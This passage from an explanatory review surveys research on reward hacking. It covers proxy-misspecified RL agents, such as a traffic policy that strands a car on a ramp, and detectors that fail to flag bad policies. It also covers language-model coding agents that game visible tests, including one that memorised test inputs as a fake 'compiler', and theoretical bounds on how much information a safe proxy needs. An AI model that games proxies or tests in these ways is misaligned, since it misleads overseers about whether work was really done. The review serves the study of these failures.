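| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | acceleration penalised too little | no | no |
| Traffic | lane changes penalised too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | health costs penalised too little | no | no |
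| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | smooth movement given too little weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting included | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces financial cost | yes | no |

In one traffic task, a car had to join a busy road from a ramp. Small policies merged the car, which slowed the others slightly. Large policies stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the main road, but left the stopped car's passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues call a sudden change in behaviour like this a phase transition.

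A gradual increase in skill can cause a sudden failure. In an invented example, an agent can do a task properly, for a proxy and true reward of 0.8, or attempt a trick that earns a proxy reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, with a true reward of 0 either way. As the agent's chance of success with the trick rises from 0.79 to 0.81, its best expected proxy return rises only from 0.80 to 0.81, but its true return drops from 0.8 to 0. Greater skill can also prevent this failure. If the agent learns to earn 0.95 by doing the task properly and the trick works only 90 per cent of the time, it has no reason to use the trick.

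Pan and colleagues varied three other kinds of capability. Longer training on Riverraid eventually lowered the true reward, even with a proxy for which larger policies had not lowered it. More precise control in the traffic task lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing for infections in the epidemic task lowered the true reward slightly, with no clear effect on the proxy reward. The last two results are weaker evidence of exploitation because the agents did not gain proxy reward.

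Some of the failures also depend on the choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the larger policies reduced the patient's health risk, as the proxy required, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because they took the patient's costs as the true reward. A designer who put health first would probably call the same policies an improvement.

Checking the correlation between proxy and true rewards, or comparing policies with a trusted one, gave little protection. The two rewards usually had a clearly positive correlation even when true reward fell, although the correlation was lower for trained policies than early in training. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted, moderately good policy. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable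 one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 89 per cent on a traffic task but 45 per cent on the epidemic task, and each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

### Language models from 2025 and 2026

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* asserts that the risks of reward hacking rise directly with capability. The evidence from language models is more mixed, partly because capability can mean a larger model, more reinforcement learning or greater skill at the task.

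Model size alone has inconsistent effects. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a large policy as for a small one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in small grid worlds with an observed reward and a hidden safety score. Training raised the observed reward but not the safety score, even with models of up to 14 billion parameters. In contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that hacking in one environment became substantial only at 7 billion parameters, where the hacking measure was 0.48. It reached 0.65 at 14 billion.

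The amount of reinforcement learning may matter more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often language models exploit the scoring in tasks that involve tools. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such evaluations, reports that the exploit rate on this benchmark was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a closely related model that had further reinforcement learning. The review calls this suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons across models, which also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

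Greater skill had the opposite effect in a test of programming agents. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for models with better results on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but it never disappeared.

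This is weaker evidence about exploitation than it seems. The visible scores were nearly equal, so a smaller gap means a better hidden score, and an agent can fail hidden tests through lack of skill as well as by gaming the visible ones. Some agents did cheat outright, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But stronger models tended to do better on the true objective, whereas larger policies did worse in five of Pan and colleagues' nine cases.

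Harder tasks and longer searches reduced this advantage. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. Developers tend to give stronger models larger tasks, so agents could overstate their success more even if each new model is more reliable than the last on a fixed task.

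### The information a safe proxy needs

These experiments test particular proxies, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information any proxy would need to contain to be safe for an extremely capable agent. They consider rewards that depend only on the outcome, meaning a whole course of events, and not on how the agent brings it about. Each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment perfectly and fully optimises the proxy, but the designer has to choose the proxy without knowing the environment.

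Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference values. The contemporary value is the best average true reward that a policy can earn when it is chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot with random control settings would probably fall over and lie still, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the true reward that results when a capable agent optimises the best reward function chosen without that information. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be far lower, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call performance catastrophic if it is below a safety threshold v, which the designer sets between these two values.

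The bound on information, in bits, is

information ≥ (1/p) · [ v·log₂(v/b) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)) ]

Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. An agent aiming for a particular outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, of achieving it, and the attainability p is the highest such chance for any outcome. Fully optimising a proxy leads to catastrophe if the proxy has less information about the true reward than the bound requires, and may do so even if it has more.

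| Threshold v | Baseline b | Attainability p | Expression in brackets | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 2.3 bits | 233 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 bits | 2.3 million bits (0.29 megabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9.0 bits | 9.0 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10¹² | 2.3 bits | 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) |

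The requirement rises less than fourfold if the baseline is 10,000 times smaller, but a millionfold if attainability is a million times smaller. The conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical therefore depends almost entirely on attainability.

A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is nearly eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues used in their largest experiments, but a large company could collect them. Nobody could collect 2.3 trillion. (Comparisons are not the only source of information, since a reward model built on a language model can also draw on what its training text reveals about human preferences.)

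Marklund and colleagues give much larger figures, estimating that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the expression in brackets measures how hard it is to find some safe outcome, not how long its full description would be. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, finding one takes only about 7 bits, however detailed the outcomes are. For the expression to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

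### A proof for a simple case

The factor 1/p is easiest to understand in a special case that Marklund and colleagues work through. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. A share b of outcomes is safe, and whether one outcome is safe is independent of whether any other is. Each outcome is attainable with probability p, again independently.

If p is one in a million, this is equivalent to sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups and then drawing one group, whose outcomes are the only attainable ones. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. The designer does not know which group will be drawn, so to meet a threshold of 0.5, the outcome with the highest proxy reward has to be safe in about half of the groups.

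An uninformed favourite is safe only 1 per cent of the time. Raising this to 50 per cent takes at least 2.3 bits of information about the rewards in that group. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 bits for each of the million groups. (Some groups may receive more information than others, but because the required information is a convex function of the success rate, uneven treatment cannot lower the total.)

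The designer would need to supply far less information if they could wait until the environment had determined which group is attainable. The proxy would then only have to be right about that group, and the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. This supports Marklund and colleagues' suggestion that agents should keep learning what people want while they work, which resembles the regular updates in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy. Waiting assumes that people can judge the available outcomes before the agent makes one of them permanent.

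### Whether rewards are independent

The proof assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of all the others, which is plainly false of human preferences. Someone who learns that a blackout on Monday is bad can infer that a blackout on Tuesday is bad too, and reward models work only because such inferences are possible.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same reward, and rewards in different categories are independent. The bound stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of a category, meaning the chance that a capable agent can bring about some outcome in it.

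They argue that this does not always help. If the environment is deterministic, and the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable, the category is no easier to attain than any one of its outcomes, so the requirement is as large as before.

That argument depends on a strong assumption about attainability. Suppose instead that a category contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent. If no category is easier to attain than this one, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. With ten million outcomes per category, it falls to 2.3 bits.

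Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes. "The power grid runs all year without a serious failure" covers an enormous number of histories, which differ in weather, electricity demand and log files. Any one of them is almost impossible to bring about exactly, but a competent operator can bring about at least one of them in most environments. The million-to-one figure is therefore reasonable for exact histories but much too pessimistic for broad categories. Unfamiliar outcomes are harder to classify, and an extremely capable agent may reach many of them. The strength of the bound then depends on how many separate judgements people would need to make about such outcomes, which nobody has measured.

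The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues later gave an example where the two are related. People want oxygen, which the Earth has, because they evolved here. The bound does not apply in such cases. It also does not cover rewards for the agent's actions themselves, such as a reward for imitating what a person would do.

### Gains from limited optimisation

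The same paper shows that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent does not optimise it fully. In its setup, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies. For any positive amount of information, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength gives a higher average true reward than the contemporary value. This requires only that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite and that the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true return.

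The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent normal noise, where η is a small positive number. As the strength of optimisation, 1/β, increases from zero, the average true return at first rises at the rate

η · (average variance of the true return among the starting policies)

This is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation must help. With 1,000 outcomes, noise with a variance of 1 and η = 0.01, the proxy contains at most 0.07 bits of information about the true reward, but the gain may be equally small. The theorem covers a proxy with a harmless kind of error, not every proxy with that much information, and it does not specify when the designer should stop. A proxy that systematically overrates bad outcomes could lower the true return from the first step.

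### A new definition of catastrophe

Later in 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy revised their definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They call a version of the earlier definition problematic because it depends on what a maximally capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. That is hard to know, and a definition should not depend on it.

The new definition again uses two reference values. The baseline value is the true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the true return of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and comes from the simplest possible distribution, as measured by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Performance V is η-catastrophic (η here is a number from 0 to 1, unrelated to the one above) if

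V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

If the baseline is 0.6 and the orthogonal value is 0.1, a policy that earns 0.55 has lost 10 per cent of the difference between them, and one that earns 0.3 has lost 60 per cent. On this scale, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm without causing a catastrophe. Other papers use "catastrophe" differently. Kwa and colleagues' "catastrophic" policy merely fails to improve on the base policy, while Cross and colleagues' full catastrophe is the worst possible outcome.

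In the new paper's main example, a player of the building game Minecraft has spent a long time constructing a city. A short program can fill the game world with random blocks or empty air, but a program that describes a pleasant city must be much longer. The orthogonal value is therefore roughly the value of having no city. This is still better than the worst case, a city designed to horrify its owner, because describing that city would also take a long program.

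A smaller example with exact numbers uses a grid with one spot to seek and one to avoid, where people have already moved the starting point close to the good spot. The normalised baseline value is about 0.78 and the normalised orthogonal value is 0. About 0.41 of the difference comes from the good starting point and 0.37 from the improvements people would go on to make without the agent.

The paper's main text does not derive a new information bound, and the change does not affect the figures in the earlier bound. If rewards are independent across outcomes and unrelated to what is attainable, every outcome chosen without regard to human preferences has the same expected reward, so the primordial and orthogonal values are equal.

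In other settings, the primordial and orthogonal values can be far apart. A chatbot without tools might do little damage even if it pursued an arbitrary goal with great skill, so its primordial value could be close to the baseline. The orthogonal value would still represent the loss of nearly everything people have built. Under the new definition, whether a flawed proxy could lead an agent to cause such a loss is a separate question, which depends on what the agent can do.
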